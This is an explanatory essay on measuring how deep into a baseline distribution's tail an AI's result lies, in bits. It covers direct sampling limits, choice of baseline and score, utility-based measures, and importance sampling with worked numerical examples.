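# Estimating how far into the tail of a baseline distribution an AI's achievements lie

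## What tail depth means and where direct sampling stops

The tail depth of a result measures how unlikely an equally good result would be under some baseline. The baseline might be random choice, a language model before tuning, or a person picked from some population. AI developers and outside evaluators often care about events at the limits of what they can observe, such as work far better than a weaker system would produce, or a harmful action that a system takes once in a billion runs. Nobody can measure such probabilities by running the system and counting. Engineers who estimate how often a bridge will fail in an earthquake have the same problem, and most of the mathematics below comes from their field, rare-event simulation.

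The *baseline distribution* is the distribution of results we compare the achievement to. A *score* is the number or ranking that determines which results count as at least as good as the achievement. The *tail probability*, p, is the chance that one draw from the baseline scores at least as high as the achievement. *Tail depth* is −log₂ p, measured in bits.

On a multiple-choice exam with 20 questions and four options per question, someone who guesses every answer gets ten or more right with probability 0.0139. With guessers as the baseline, ten right answers therefore have a depth of 6.2 bits, fifteen have a depth of 18.0 bits, and all twenty have a depth of exactly 40 bits, two for each question. A score of zero has a depth of zero, since every guesser does at least that well. If the baseline were students who had taken the course, fifteen right answers might have a depth of a bit or two.

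The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed this measure to quantify how small a target an intelligent process hits. His version needs a ranking of outcomes and a way to measure the space of possible outcomes. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the total number of outcomes divided by the number that rank at least as high as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight outcomes. If someone achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least that good, and a probability of 2/8 is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the maximum for that space.

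The same post replaces the plain count with a default probability distribution, so that the fraction becomes the default probability of doing at least as well. A language model or a human population can then serve as the baseline. Depth reflects how hard a result is to match by chance but not how much better the result is, as *How to measure optimisation power* objects. Yudkowsky regarded the quantity as a gold standard that one could not calculate exactly for the vast majority of real problems.

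### What a bit costs

Drawing blindly from the baseline until a result is good enough takes 1/p attempts on average. For a result of b bits that is 2ᵇ attempts, so each extra bit doubles the number. In a later essay, *Worse Than Random* (2008), Yudkowsky equates 12 bits with 4,096 random tries and 100 bits with about 10³⁰. His example of a combination lock with four steps of 20 numbers has 160,000 combinations, so opening it is a 17.3-bit result. A methodical lockpicker who never repeats a combination saves one bit, because they need about 80,000 tries on average instead of 160,000.

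The number of attempts needed for a success can differ considerably from the average of 2ᵇ. After 2ᵇ attempts, the chance of at least one success is only about 63%, and a 95% chance takes roughly three times as many attempts.

One can also ask how deep the best of n draws will be. Suppose the score is continuous, so there are no ties. Then a tenth of all draws land in the top tenth of the baseline, a hundredth in the top hundredth, and so on, so the tail probability of a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The negative natural logarithm of a uniform number follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits, so even a single ordinary draw has an average depth of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

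For n draws, the depth of the best one is the largest of n such exponential numbers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) takes this reduction from Alfréd Rényi. The largest number is like the time of the last ring among n alarm clocks, each of which rings after a random, exponentially distributed wait with mean 1. The first ring comes after 1/n on average. The remaining wait of each of the other n − 1 clocks has the same distribution as at the start, so the next ring takes another 1/(n − 1) on average. The last clock therefore rings after an average of 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1. This sum is the harmonic number H_n, and dividing it by ln 2 gives the expected depth in bits.

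For n = 1,000 the result is 10.8 bits, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. This is a useful reference point when a developer shows the best of a thousand samples, because anyone who can draw a thousand samples from the baseline and recognise the best one can expect about as many bits without improving on the baseline. Ties can only lower the figure.

Tail depth is easy to confuse with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which language-model researchers often report when they select the best of n answers. The divergence is an average of how much more probable the selected answers are than under the original model. Mroueh proves that it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n in natural units, which for n = 1,000 is 8.5 bits. It can never exceed log₂ n, here 9.97 bits, because selecting among n draws cannot make any answer more than n times as probable as before. The average depth of the best draw is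 higher, about 0.8 bits above log₂ n.

### How far counting reaches

The obvious way to estimate p is *direct sampling*, which means drawing n results from the baseline, counting how many score at least as high as the achievement, and dividing by n. Beck and Zuev (2015) explain in *Rare Event Simulation* that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. Its accuracy does not depend on how many dimensions the problem has or how oddly shaped the set of successes is. This robustness is the reason to prefer direct sampling wherever it works.

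When p is small, the estimate's error can be large relative to p. The number of successes in n draws has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). For small p this is about 1/√(np), so it depends only on the expected number of successes, np. The relative error is about 10% with a hundred expected successes and 50% with four, whether n is a thousand or a trillion. Achieving a relative error of δ takes about 1/(pδ²) draws, which is a hundred million for a one-in-a-million event and a 10% error.

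Relative error matters because an estimate can have a tiny absolute error and still give no indication of how rare the event is. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is zero, the absolute error is only a billionth, but the relative error is 100%. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) therefore treats an estimate of zero as a substantial error.

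The smallest probability that n draws can measure, the *sampling resolution*, is therefore about 1/n. For any smaller probability, the expected number of successes is below one and the usual count is zero. In the exam example, 10,000 guessers produce about 139 papers with ten or more right answers, which is enough for a good estimate. The expected number with fifteen or more is only 0.04, so about 96 in 100 such experiments produce none. Perfect papers are 22 bits deeper still, and their count is also almost always zero. A formula gives these probabilities for the exam, but no such formula exists when the baseline is a language model.

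Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this limit by asking how often a random input makes a small language model produce a particular token (a word or fragment of a word) as its next output. They chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or 30 to 17 bits, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling has about an even chance of producing a target at 10⁻⁵ at least once, and about one chance in 15,000 of producing one at 10⁻⁹. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs. A target at 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many runs, so the estimate of its true probability is uncertain by about half.

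Even if none of n attempts succeeds, the result puts an upper bound on the tail probability p. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, so after n failures we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of patients and were tempted to report the risk as zero.

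In bits, the rule gives a lower bound of log₂ n − 1.6 on the depth. Ten thousand failures show that the depth is at least 11.7 bits, but they provide little evidence about how much greater it is. All 10,000 draws will fail about 74% of the time if the true depth is 15 bits, and practically every time if it is 60 bits. The observation is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely at 60 bits as at 15, even though the chance of success on a single draw differs by a factor of 35 trillion.

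| Draws from the baseline | Depth measurable to about 10% of p (100 expected successes) | Depth with one expected success | Floor on depth after zero successes (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.6 bits | 13.3 bits | 11.7 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 bits | 19.9 bits | 18.3 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | 23.3 bits | 29.9 bits | 28.3 bits |

More computing power raises the floor only slowly. Establishing a floor of 30 bits takes 3.2 billion failed attempts, which cost 32 million dollars at a cent each. A floor of 60 bits would cost about 35 quadrillion dollars.

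Reporting the floor as if it were the estimate would understate the depth of an AI's achievement, possibly by dozens of bits. A similar problem occurs in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulatory guidance favours the 3/n rule for assigning a frequency to side effects that no trial participant had and that doctors reported only after the drug went on sale. This can give some side effects a higher official frequency than their real one.

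A Bayesian calculation gives a finite estimate of depth after zero successes, but the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Beck and Zuev describe the standard version, which starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After 10,000 failures, the average depth under the updated distribution is 14.1 bits. The estimate is the same whether the true depth is 15 bits or 60, because the starting assumption gave depths of 60 bits or more a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low for 10,000 failures to make such depths plausible.

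### Errors in bits

Once a method produces a positive estimate of p, an error of a factor of two changes the depth by only one bit, whether p is a tenth or a trillionth. Four successes, which give a relative error of 50%, are enough to fix the depth to within a bit or so. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) says of a related problem in statistics that when quantities range over many orders of magnitude, it is often more meaningful to estimate the logarithm.

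An estimate of zero, however, means infinite depth. Wu and Hilton ran into this problem when scoring their methods, many of which often returned zero. Their scoring formula uses the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one, which is undefined when the estimate is zero, so they had to pass every estimate through a fitted curve that adds a small constant.

Even if a method never returns zero, an estimate of p that is right on average gives a depth that is too high on average. Suppose a method is equally likely to return half the true p or one and a half times the true p, so that its average is exactly p. The low estimate overstates the depth by 1 bit and the high one understates it by only 0.58, so the depth is 0.21 bits too high on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of the logs is never more than the log of the average.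 For small errors, the bias grows with the square of the relative error and is negligible (about 0.007 bits when the relative error is 10%).

The lopsidedness becomes severe for large errors. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) pairs Jensen's inequality with Markov's inequality. For any unbiased estimate of p that can't be negative, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of understating the depth by more than k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ. So an unbiased method will understate the depth by more than ten bits at most once in 1,024 runs on average. There is no such limit on overstatement, because a method can overstate the depth by ten or fifty bits on almost every run and still be unbiased, provided that it very rarely returns a value of p large enough to make up the average.

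Direct sampling does this on the exam. With 10,000 guessers and a target of fifteen right answers, no guesser reaches the target in about 96 of 100 experiments, so the estimated probability is zero and the estimated depth is infinite. In nearly all the rest, one guesser reaches it, which gives an estimate of one in 10,000. That is 26 times too high and corresponds to a depth of 13.3 bits. The estimated probabilities average out to the correct value, but no single experiment gives a depth close to the true 18 bits.

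Tail estimates typically make an event look rarer than it is. This makes an AI's achievements look more impressive and, more seriously, makes a system with a dangerous behaviour look safer. Averaging the probabilities from several runs before taking the logarithm partly corrects the error. If two runs of an unbiased method give 10 bits and 20 bits, averaging the depths gives 15 bits, while averaging the probabilities first gives 11.0 bits. The second figure is more trustworthy because large overestimates of the probability are rare, while large underestimates can be common.

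In favourable settings, according to *Safe Start* (2026), variance-reduction techniques cut the required number of draws from proportional to 1/p to logarithmic in 1/p. The number of draws then grows roughly in proportion to the depth, whereas with direct sampling it doubles with every bit. Three families of methods are designed to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and reweights each draw to correct for the change. Splitting breaks the event into a chain of likelier steps, copies the runs that get furthest, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps together. Extreme value extrapolation fits a curve to the highest scores in an ordinary sample and extends it beyond the data.

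## Choosing the baseline and the score

An achievement's tail depth depends on the baseline and the score. Changing either can change the depth by hundreds of bits.

### One test, several baselines

In *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, Stimpson (2011) studied a technique in which a computer evolves programs by recombining and mutating the best ones so far. Each program had to sort three shuffled lists, of 10, 30 and 50 numbers, and passed if it sorted all three correctly. Stimpson also generated large numbers of random valid programs, without evolution, and counted how many passed.

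The share of random programs that worked depended on which instructions they could use. With a ready-made loop and an instruction that swaps two numbers if they are out of order, about one in 760 worked. Working programs were far rarer when they had to build loops from jumps and counters, and rarer still when comparing and swapping were separate instructions.

The table adds other baselines for the same test. In Python, the eight characters `f=sorted` define a function that sorts lists, so random typing has some chance of passing. The pass rates for the language model and the programmers are assumptions for illustration.

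| Baseline | Chance of passing | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Putting each list in a random order | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | 344 bits |
| Eight random keyboard characters, run as Python | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 52.6 bits |
| Random valid program, simplest instructions | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 24.9 bits |
| Random valid program, conditional swap but no ready-made loop | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 18.6 bits |
| Random valid program, conditional swap and loop | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 9.6 bits |
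| Untuned language model that passes half the time | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Programmers, nine in ten of whom pass | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |

The depth is so much greater against random orderings because each list has to come out right separately. The list of 50 numbers alone contributes 214 bits. A program that sorts one list by a general rule will usually sort the others too, so extra lists add little to the depth against random programs. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Measuring Optimization Power*, that if people can see an obvious program that computes many solutions, they find all the solutions together no more impressive than writing the program.

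The other differences come from how much relevant structure each baseline already contains. Most random text is not a program at all, while a random valid program at least runs. Python's designers had already written the sorting function, and without it a random typist would have to get many more characters right, at 6.6 bits each. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proved a related result about searches in which the only information about a candidate program is its score. Under certain conditions, each bit of structure that a designer builds into the search removes at most one bit of searching, so it at most halves the number of candidates left to try. The theorem concerns worst cases with a single correct program, so it does not strictly cover Stimpson's experiment, where many programs work. Still, the 15-bit gap between the simplest and richest instruction sets can be read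 in a similar way, as work that Stimpson did by supplying the loop and the conditional swap.

A language model has learned much more structure of this kind from code that people wrote. The relevant probability is that of writing any program that passes, which can be far higher than that of writing one particular program. There are so many ways to write a sort that a model might produce a particular sorting program with probability 2⁻⁶⁰ and still pass half the time, which makes the depth 1 bit rather than 60.

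"An untuned language model" is an incomplete description of a baseline, because the pass rate also depends on the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools and the time allowed. Similarly, programmers' pass rate depends on who they are and whether they can look things up.

Depth also depends on the score. A slow sorting program and a fast one have the same depth if the score records only whether a program passes, but the fast one is deeper if the score also ranks passing programs by speed.

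### Objections to counting bits

One objection to depth is that it ignores how much better one result is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI that finds a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, and argues that such an AI is not one to fear. A reply in the discussion attributes the small gain to the task. If half of all solutions already reach 99% of the maximum value, finding one of them takes a single bit, and a hundred more bits can add at most another 1%. That seems right, but a reader who sees only the number of bits cannot tell that the task leaves so little room for improvement, so evaluators should report the score alongside the depth.

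Another commenter objects that depth is a poor guide to how sophisticated a method is. Solving x + y = z for y is trivial and finding values that make a complicated logical formula true can be extremely hard, but one can choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. Stimpson's results are a milder example. Working programs were 80 times rarer with the simplest instructions than with the conditional swap and no ready-made loop, but evolution took about as long in both cases, with medians of 34,934 and 30,101 generations. Stimpson's tentative explanation is that a single conditional swap slightly improves a list, so evolution favoured programs with more swaps even when the extra swap broke a half-built loop.

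A more demanding baseline addresses much of this objection. If the baseline is ordinary software, which can subtract, the subtraction has a depth of about zero, but a hard logical formula can still be deep. The achievement and the baseline should also have the same time limit, because a program that tries every possibility will eventually find the best one.

Another objection is that the number of bits depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. If we count all outcomes equally, listing the failures in finer detail makes success look rarer. For continuous outcomes, *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points to the Bertrand paradox, in which "choose a random chord of a circle" has several reasonable meanings. Depending on the meaning, the chord has a 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 chance of being longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle, which gives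 depths of 1, 1.6 or 2 bits.

The effect can be large. When Stimpson raised the number of variables available to the programs from 2 to 20, the depth of the same sorting test rose from 9.6 to 18.9 bits, although two variables were enough for the task. Program length mattered less. Increasing it from 3 instructions to 20 lowered the depth from 10.8 to 8.1 bits, and Langdon and Poli likewise found that the density of the best solutions to another standard problem changed only slowly with program size. Random Python text shows why length need not matter much. Anything after a `#` is a comment, so every text that starts with `f=sorted#` works, and the depth is at most 59.1 bits however long the text is.

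This objection is much weaker when the baseline is a real process, such as a language model or a group of people. If we count one of the model's failures as two, its probability is divided between them and the chance of success stays the same. We still have to choose the process, but everyone can see which one we chose.

If the baseline can never produce the result, the depth is infinite. Someone who types only letters cannot define a Python function, because that takes punctuation. The infinite depth is correct, but every result the typist can't produce gets the same value, so those results can't be compared. One remedy is to mix in a broader distribution. If the typist used the whole keyboard in one attempt in a hundred, the depth of `f=sorted` would be 59.2 bits. With one attempt in a thousand, it would be 62.5 bits. Because the depth depends on the mixture, an evaluator has to report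 the mixture too. Language models normally give every token some probability, but common sampling settings exclude the least likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible.

The main danger in practice is choosing the score after seeing the result. Any particular sequence of 30 fair coin flips has probability 2⁻³⁰, so a score that ranks the observed sequence first gives it 30 bits. Suppose an evaluator considers K scores and reports the one with the greatest depth. The chance that a draw from the baseline reaches b bits on at least one of them is at most K × 2⁻ᵇ, so subtracting log₂ K bits is enough to correct for the choice. For a thousand scores, the correction is about 10 bits.

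Often nobody knows how many scores the evaluator would have considered. One can then take the improbability of the result in bits and subtract the number of bits needed to describe the score in a language fixed beforehand. A particular sequence of 30 fair coin flips has 30 bits of improbability, but specifying it takes about 30 bits, so nothing is left. Yudkowsky suggests a similar calculation for a mind whose goals we have to infer from its behaviour. Some of the evidence is needed to infer the goals, and only the rest supports the hypothesis that the mind exists. Fixing the score in advance is simpler than making these corrections.

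A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares depth to a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing interesting is going on. If any capable system would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that a system is not capable, even though the baseline would match it only once in 1,024 draws. This is a good reason not to read depth as the probability that a system is capable, which also depends on how likely a capable system would be to produce the result.

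### Alternatives based on utility

Several writers have tried to account for the size of an improvement by using utility, a number that represents how good an outcome is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Utility has no natural zero, so the post measures it from the worst possible outcome. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome provides 4 of the 7 units. Achieving it scores log₂(7/4), or 0.81 bits, compared with an ordinary depth of 1.58 bits.

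The post is right that the measure is fragile, because an outcome that never happens can change the score. It argues that adding an impossible outcome with a terrible utility can make the score arbitrarily low, but its formula doesn't give that result. If the impossible outcome has a utility of −1,000, all three real outcomes are about equally far above the worst one, and the best scores 1.58 bits, which is roughly its ordinary tail depth.

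The post also discusses researcher John Wentworth's proposal to convert utilities into probabilities, which makes the difference in bits between two actions equal to the difference in their expected utility. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so halving it would double the number of bits.

A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists six formal requirements for a measure of optimisation. The measure should change continuously, and changing the zero or the unit of utility should not affect it. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same and should rise whenever expected utility rises. Its value for an uncertain outcome should be the average of its values for the possible results. The sequel proves that any measure with all six properties is expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit.

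Tail depth fails some of these requirements. With the same three outcomes, getting the middle one for certain has an expected utility of 3 and a depth of 0.58 bits, while a coin flip between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 but an average depth of 0.79 bits. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) argues more generally that a ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare such gambles. Averaging depths gives a comparison, but each depth reflects how rare the outcome is under the baseline, not how good it is.

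Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging requirement. His measure is the smallest change, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would raise the baseline distribution's expected utility to the level achieved. This fixes the example above, where the certain middle outcome now scores 0.14 bits and the coin flip, which is worse than the baseline on average, scores −0.02 under the sequel's extension to losses. However, an action that guarantees the best outcome scores infinity if the baseline sometimes falls short of it.

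Later work moved towards prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it maximises some utility function. This helps assess whether a system has a goal, but not how rare one of its results is.

Evaluators rarely have an agreed utility function, and they often have a single result rather than a full distribution. Tail depth needs only a ranking and a baseline, so reporting it with the raw score is usually more practical. *Optimisation Measures* acknowledges that clear use cases might guide the search for a good measure better than the analogy with information theory.

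### What access to the baseline allows

The choice of baseline also limits which estimation methods are available. Importance sampling weights each draw by its probability under the baseline divided by its probability under the proposal, the distribution actually sampled from, so the evaluator needs both probabilities. Splitting doesn't need these probabilities, but the evaluator must be able to pause a run, copy it and continue each copy with fresh randomness. Extreme value extrapolation needs only finished samples.

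| Baseline | Can the evaluator compute probabilities? | Can the evaluator copy unfinished runs? | Methods beyond counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Closed model behind an interface | Usually not in full | Only if the interface can continue a partial answer | Extrapolation, sometimes splitting |
| Agent in a software environment | For the agent's actions, if its model is open | If the environment allows snapshots | Depends on the model and the environment |
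| Human population | No | No | Extrapolation |

With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, an evaluator can calculate the probability of each token and multiply these to get the probability of a whole answer. The evaluator can also copy an unfinished answer by saving the text so far. A closed model may return only finished answers, but some interfaces also reveal some token probabilities or let the user supply the beginning of an answer, so the classification depends on the interface as well as the model.

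If evaluators draw prompts from a known distribution, they know the probability of each prompt even when the model is closed. RARETRAP's constructed prompt distribution is an example (see the section on splitting). Evaluators can then sample prompts from a different distribution and reweight them. The model's unknown answer probabilities are the same under both distributions, so they cancel out of the weights.

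The same cancellation helps with agents. If the evaluator changes only how the agent chooses its actions, the importance weight depends only on the probabilities of those actions, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the probabilities of the environment's responses. For splitting, the evaluator has to save the state of the environment along with the agent's memory. This is easy for files on a virtual machine, but not for a live website or an email exchange with a real person.

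Nobody can copy a person halfway through a task, so extrapolation is the only one of the three methods left for human baselines. It needs a graded score, such as the one in Stimpson's test, which runs from −1 for a perfectly reversed list to 1 for a perfectly sorted one. With such a score, the evaluator can see from the best failures how close the baseline came to passing. If the only data are finished attempts marked pass or fail, there is no curve to extend, and the evaluator can only count passes. A later section covers what small human samples can show.

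## How importance sampling estimates a small probability

Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution that favours the event, then gives each success less weight to correct for this. In the 20-question exam, we want the probability that a guesser gets at least 15 answers right. A sample of 10,000 guessers usually contains nobody who does, so we instead simulate students who answer each question correctly with probability 3/4. About 62% of them get 15 or more. A particular pattern of k right and 20 − k wrong answers has probability (1/4)ᵏ × (3/4)²⁰⁻ᵏ for a guesser and (3/4)ᵏ × (1/4)²⁰⁻ᵏ for one of these students. The importance weight is the guesser's probability divided by the student's, which simplifies to 3²⁰⁻²ᵏ. A student with 15 right answers therefore counts as 1/59,049 of a success, and one with 16 as 1/531,441. To get the estimate, we add up the weights of the successful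 students and divide by the number of all students, successful or not. With 10,000 students, the standard error is 1.7% of the true probability, or 0.025 bits on a depth of 18.0 bits.

### The estimator and the ideal proposal

In general, let f(x) be the probability of a result x under the baseline, g(x) its probability under the proposal, and w(x) = f(x)/g(x) its weight. (For continuous results, densities take the place of probabilities.) The tail probability p is the sum of f(x) over all successes. Since f(x) = g(x)w(x), p is also the average, over draws from the proposal, of a quantity that equals w(x) for a success and zero for a failure. The estimate from n draws is

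p̂ = (1/n) × (the sum of w(xᵢ) over the successful draws).

This is unbiased as long as the proposal gives some chance to every success that the baseline can produce. The condition is weak, and bad proposals meet it as easily as good ones. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove that a related estimator for simulated weather extremes stays unbiased however poorly they steer the simulation. The choice of proposal affects the variance, which is

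(1/n) × (the sum of f(x)²/g(x) over all successes, minus p²).

The variance falls to zero if every draw succeeds and every success has the same weight. Both hold when g(x) = f(x)/p for successes and zero for failures, which is the baseline conditioned on the event. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives p exactly. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because calculating the weights requires p. But it shows that a good proposal should succeed often and produce successes in roughly the same proportions as the baseline does.

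Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into these two parts. If r is the chance that a draw from the proposal succeeds, then n times the relative variance (the variance divided by p²) is

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

The first term comes from failed draws. In the second, χ² is the chi-square divergence, which measures how unevenly the proposal changes the probabilities of different successes. It is zero if the proposal makes all successes more likely by the same factor.

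A standard test case is the chance that a normal variable Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 6. The exact probability p is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 29.9 bits. The proposal is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred at 6. The weight of a draw x is then e^(18 − 6x), and half the draws exceed 6. The sum of f²/g is e³⁶ × P(Z > 12), which is 7.87 times p². With 10,000 draws, the relative error is therefore √(6.87/10,000), or 2.6%. Direct sampling would need about 1.5 trillion draws for the same relative error.

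Failed draws account for only 1 of the 6.87 in relative variance per draw, and unequal weights account for the rest. When Z exceeds 6, it averages 6.16, but the proposal's successes average 6.80, so many of them contribute almost nothing to the estimate. A draw at 7 has only 1/403 of the weight of a draw at 6. An exponential distribution that starts at 6 and has an average excess of 1/6 matches the baseline distribution above 6 much better. All its draws succeed, and the relative error is about 5% with a single draw and 0.05% with 10,000.

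### Missing part of the event

The event "above 6 or below −5" has a true probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or 21.7 bits, almost all of it from the lower tail. If the normal proposal is still centred at 6, the chance that a draw falls below −5 is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸, so no realistic sample will contain such a draw. The evaluator sees the same draws with the same weights as before and reports 29.9 bits with an error bar of 0.04 bits, although the estimated probability is 292 times too small.

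The estimator is still unbiased here. A draw just below −5 would have a weight of about 7 × 10²⁰, so if one appeared among 10,000 draws, the estimated "probability" would be about 7 × 10¹⁶. Such estimates are so rare that the estimator's average is still correct. Direct sampling would produce a draw in the lower tail about once in every 3.5 million draws, so this proposal is much worse than direct sampling for this event.

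In this example the proposal was aimed at the less likely part of the event, but aiming at the most likely part can also fail. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) constructed cases where a standard theoretical recipe for choosing the proposal gives an estimate whose variance grows as the event gets rarer, or is even infinite. In all of these cases the event can happen in more than one way, and the recipe does not account for the less likely ways.

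How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If we centre the proposal at −5 instead, it misses the part above 6, which holds only 0.3% of the probability we are estimating. Nearly every run of 10,000 draws comes within a few percent of the truth, which is close enough to estimate depth. Yet the variance formula gives a relative error of about 4 billion, because it includes draws above 6 that in practice never occur. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) discuss a similar case and argue that variance is a misleading way to rank proposals.

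Glasserman and Wang address this by giving the neglected regions explicit weight in the proposal. With 10,000 draws, half from a normal centred at 6 and half from one centred at −5, the estimate is 21.7 bits with a relative error of 3.5%. This works only if the evaluator knows that both regions exist, and a language model's successes could include kinds of answer that nobody has thought of. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling will probably fail to give a positive estimate if the search finds no examples of success.

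A more general precaution is to mix some of the baseline into the proposal. If one draw in ten comes from the baseline, no weight can exceed 10, and the method never needs more than about ten times as many draws as direct sampling. But the draws can still miss the same region. In the two-tailed example, about 1,000 of the 10,000 draws would come from the baseline, and the chance that any of them falls below −5 is only 0.03%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, mix the two models at every token instead. Every possible answer can then still be drawn, but the limit applies to each token's weight, and the product of those weights over a long answer can still be enormous.

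### Why most runs give too small a probability

The estimated probability can be too low even if the proposal covers the whole event. Suppose we centre the proposal for P(Z > 6) at 9 and take 100 draws. Nearly all of them exceed 6, but most of the event's probability lies just above 6, where few draws land. In a typical run, the lowest draw above 6 is at about 6.6 and the estimated depth is about 34 bits, roughly the depth of exceeding 6.4. About four runs in five underestimate the probability. The others overestimate it because a draw lands close enough to 6, and a single draw just above 6 would make the estimate 14 times too high.

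The same thing happens whenever the proposal rarely produces some of the successes. Most samples then contain none of them, and the few samples that contain one give it a large weight to make up for the samples that don't. Choi and Glynn work this out for sums of many independent variables. With too few draws, a poor proposal gives either zero or roughly the probability of a smaller event contained in the event of interest. For example, if we centre the proposal at 3 instead of 9, 87 out of 100 runs of 100 draws each contain no success.

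The run centred at 9 is more dangerous than a run that returns zero, because its many successes hide the problem. One way to check for this is to calculate the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, with failures counted as zero. It equals n if all n weights are equal and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. With 10,000 draws, the normal proposal centred at 6 has an effective sample size of about 1,270 for the event Z > 6. For the 100 draws centred at 9, it is often close to 1, because the lowest success supplies most of the total weight. In this situation, called *weight collapse*, the estimate depends on one or two draws even though the sample looks large.

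A low effective sample size is a good reason to reject an estimate, but an estimate can have a high one and still miss a whole region of successes. In the two-tailed example, the evaluator again sees an effective sample size of about 1,270, because the sample contains no draws from the missing region that would lower it. Yang and colleagues, who use effective sample size to tune their proposals, warn that they can't use the observed weights to confirm that a proposal covers successes they haven't seen.

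Estimating the variance from the sample has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance, the estimated variance will very probably dip below it within a fixed number of draws, however hard the problem is. The number in their proof is astronomically large, so this is an objection in principle. But they also show the problem in a simple case, where each draw was 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small up to a million draws, but comparison with the known answer showed that it was misleading.

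They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches, and accepting the estimate only if this average is below about 1%. This catches weight collapse but can still pass when the sample has missed an important region. In their own counterexample, the proposal chooses evenly among N points, while the target distribution puts about half its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that point, all the weights are equal and the check passes.

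### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis also give the number of draws that a proposal needs, which is roughly eᴸ, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the conditioned baseline to the proposal, in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). L is the average, over successes in the proportions in which the baseline produces them, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each success is under the conditioned baseline than under the proposal.

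More exactly, suppose the logarithm varies by much less than t from one success to another. Then, by the theorem, e^(L + t) draws are enough for a small relative error, but with only e^(L − t) draws the estimate will very probably be well below p.

Direct sampling is importance sampling with the baseline as the proposal. Every success is 1/p times as probable under the conditioned baseline as under the baseline, so the divergence is ln(1/p) and the formula correctly gives 1/p draws. A proposal helps only if its divergence is smaller than the depth of the event. The examples so far compare as follows.

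| Event | Proposal | True depth | Usual result with 10,000 draws | Divergence | Rough number of draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | The baseline itself | 29.9 bits | No successes | 20.7 nats | 10⁹ |
| Above 6 | Normal centred at 6 | 29.9 bits | 29.9 bits | 1.8 nats | 6 |
| Above 6 or below −5 | The baseline itself | 21.7 bits | No successes | 15.1 nats | 3.5 × 10⁶ |
| Above 6 or below −5 | Normal centred at 6 | 21.7 bits | 29.9 bits | 64 nats | 6 × 10²⁷ |
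| Above 6 or below −5 | Half at 6, half at −5 | 21.7 bits | 21.7 bits | 2.3 nats | 10 |

The last column gives only the order of magnitude of the number of draws needed for a roughly correct estimate. Reducing the relative error to a few percent takes thousands of draws, even with a good proposal distribution.

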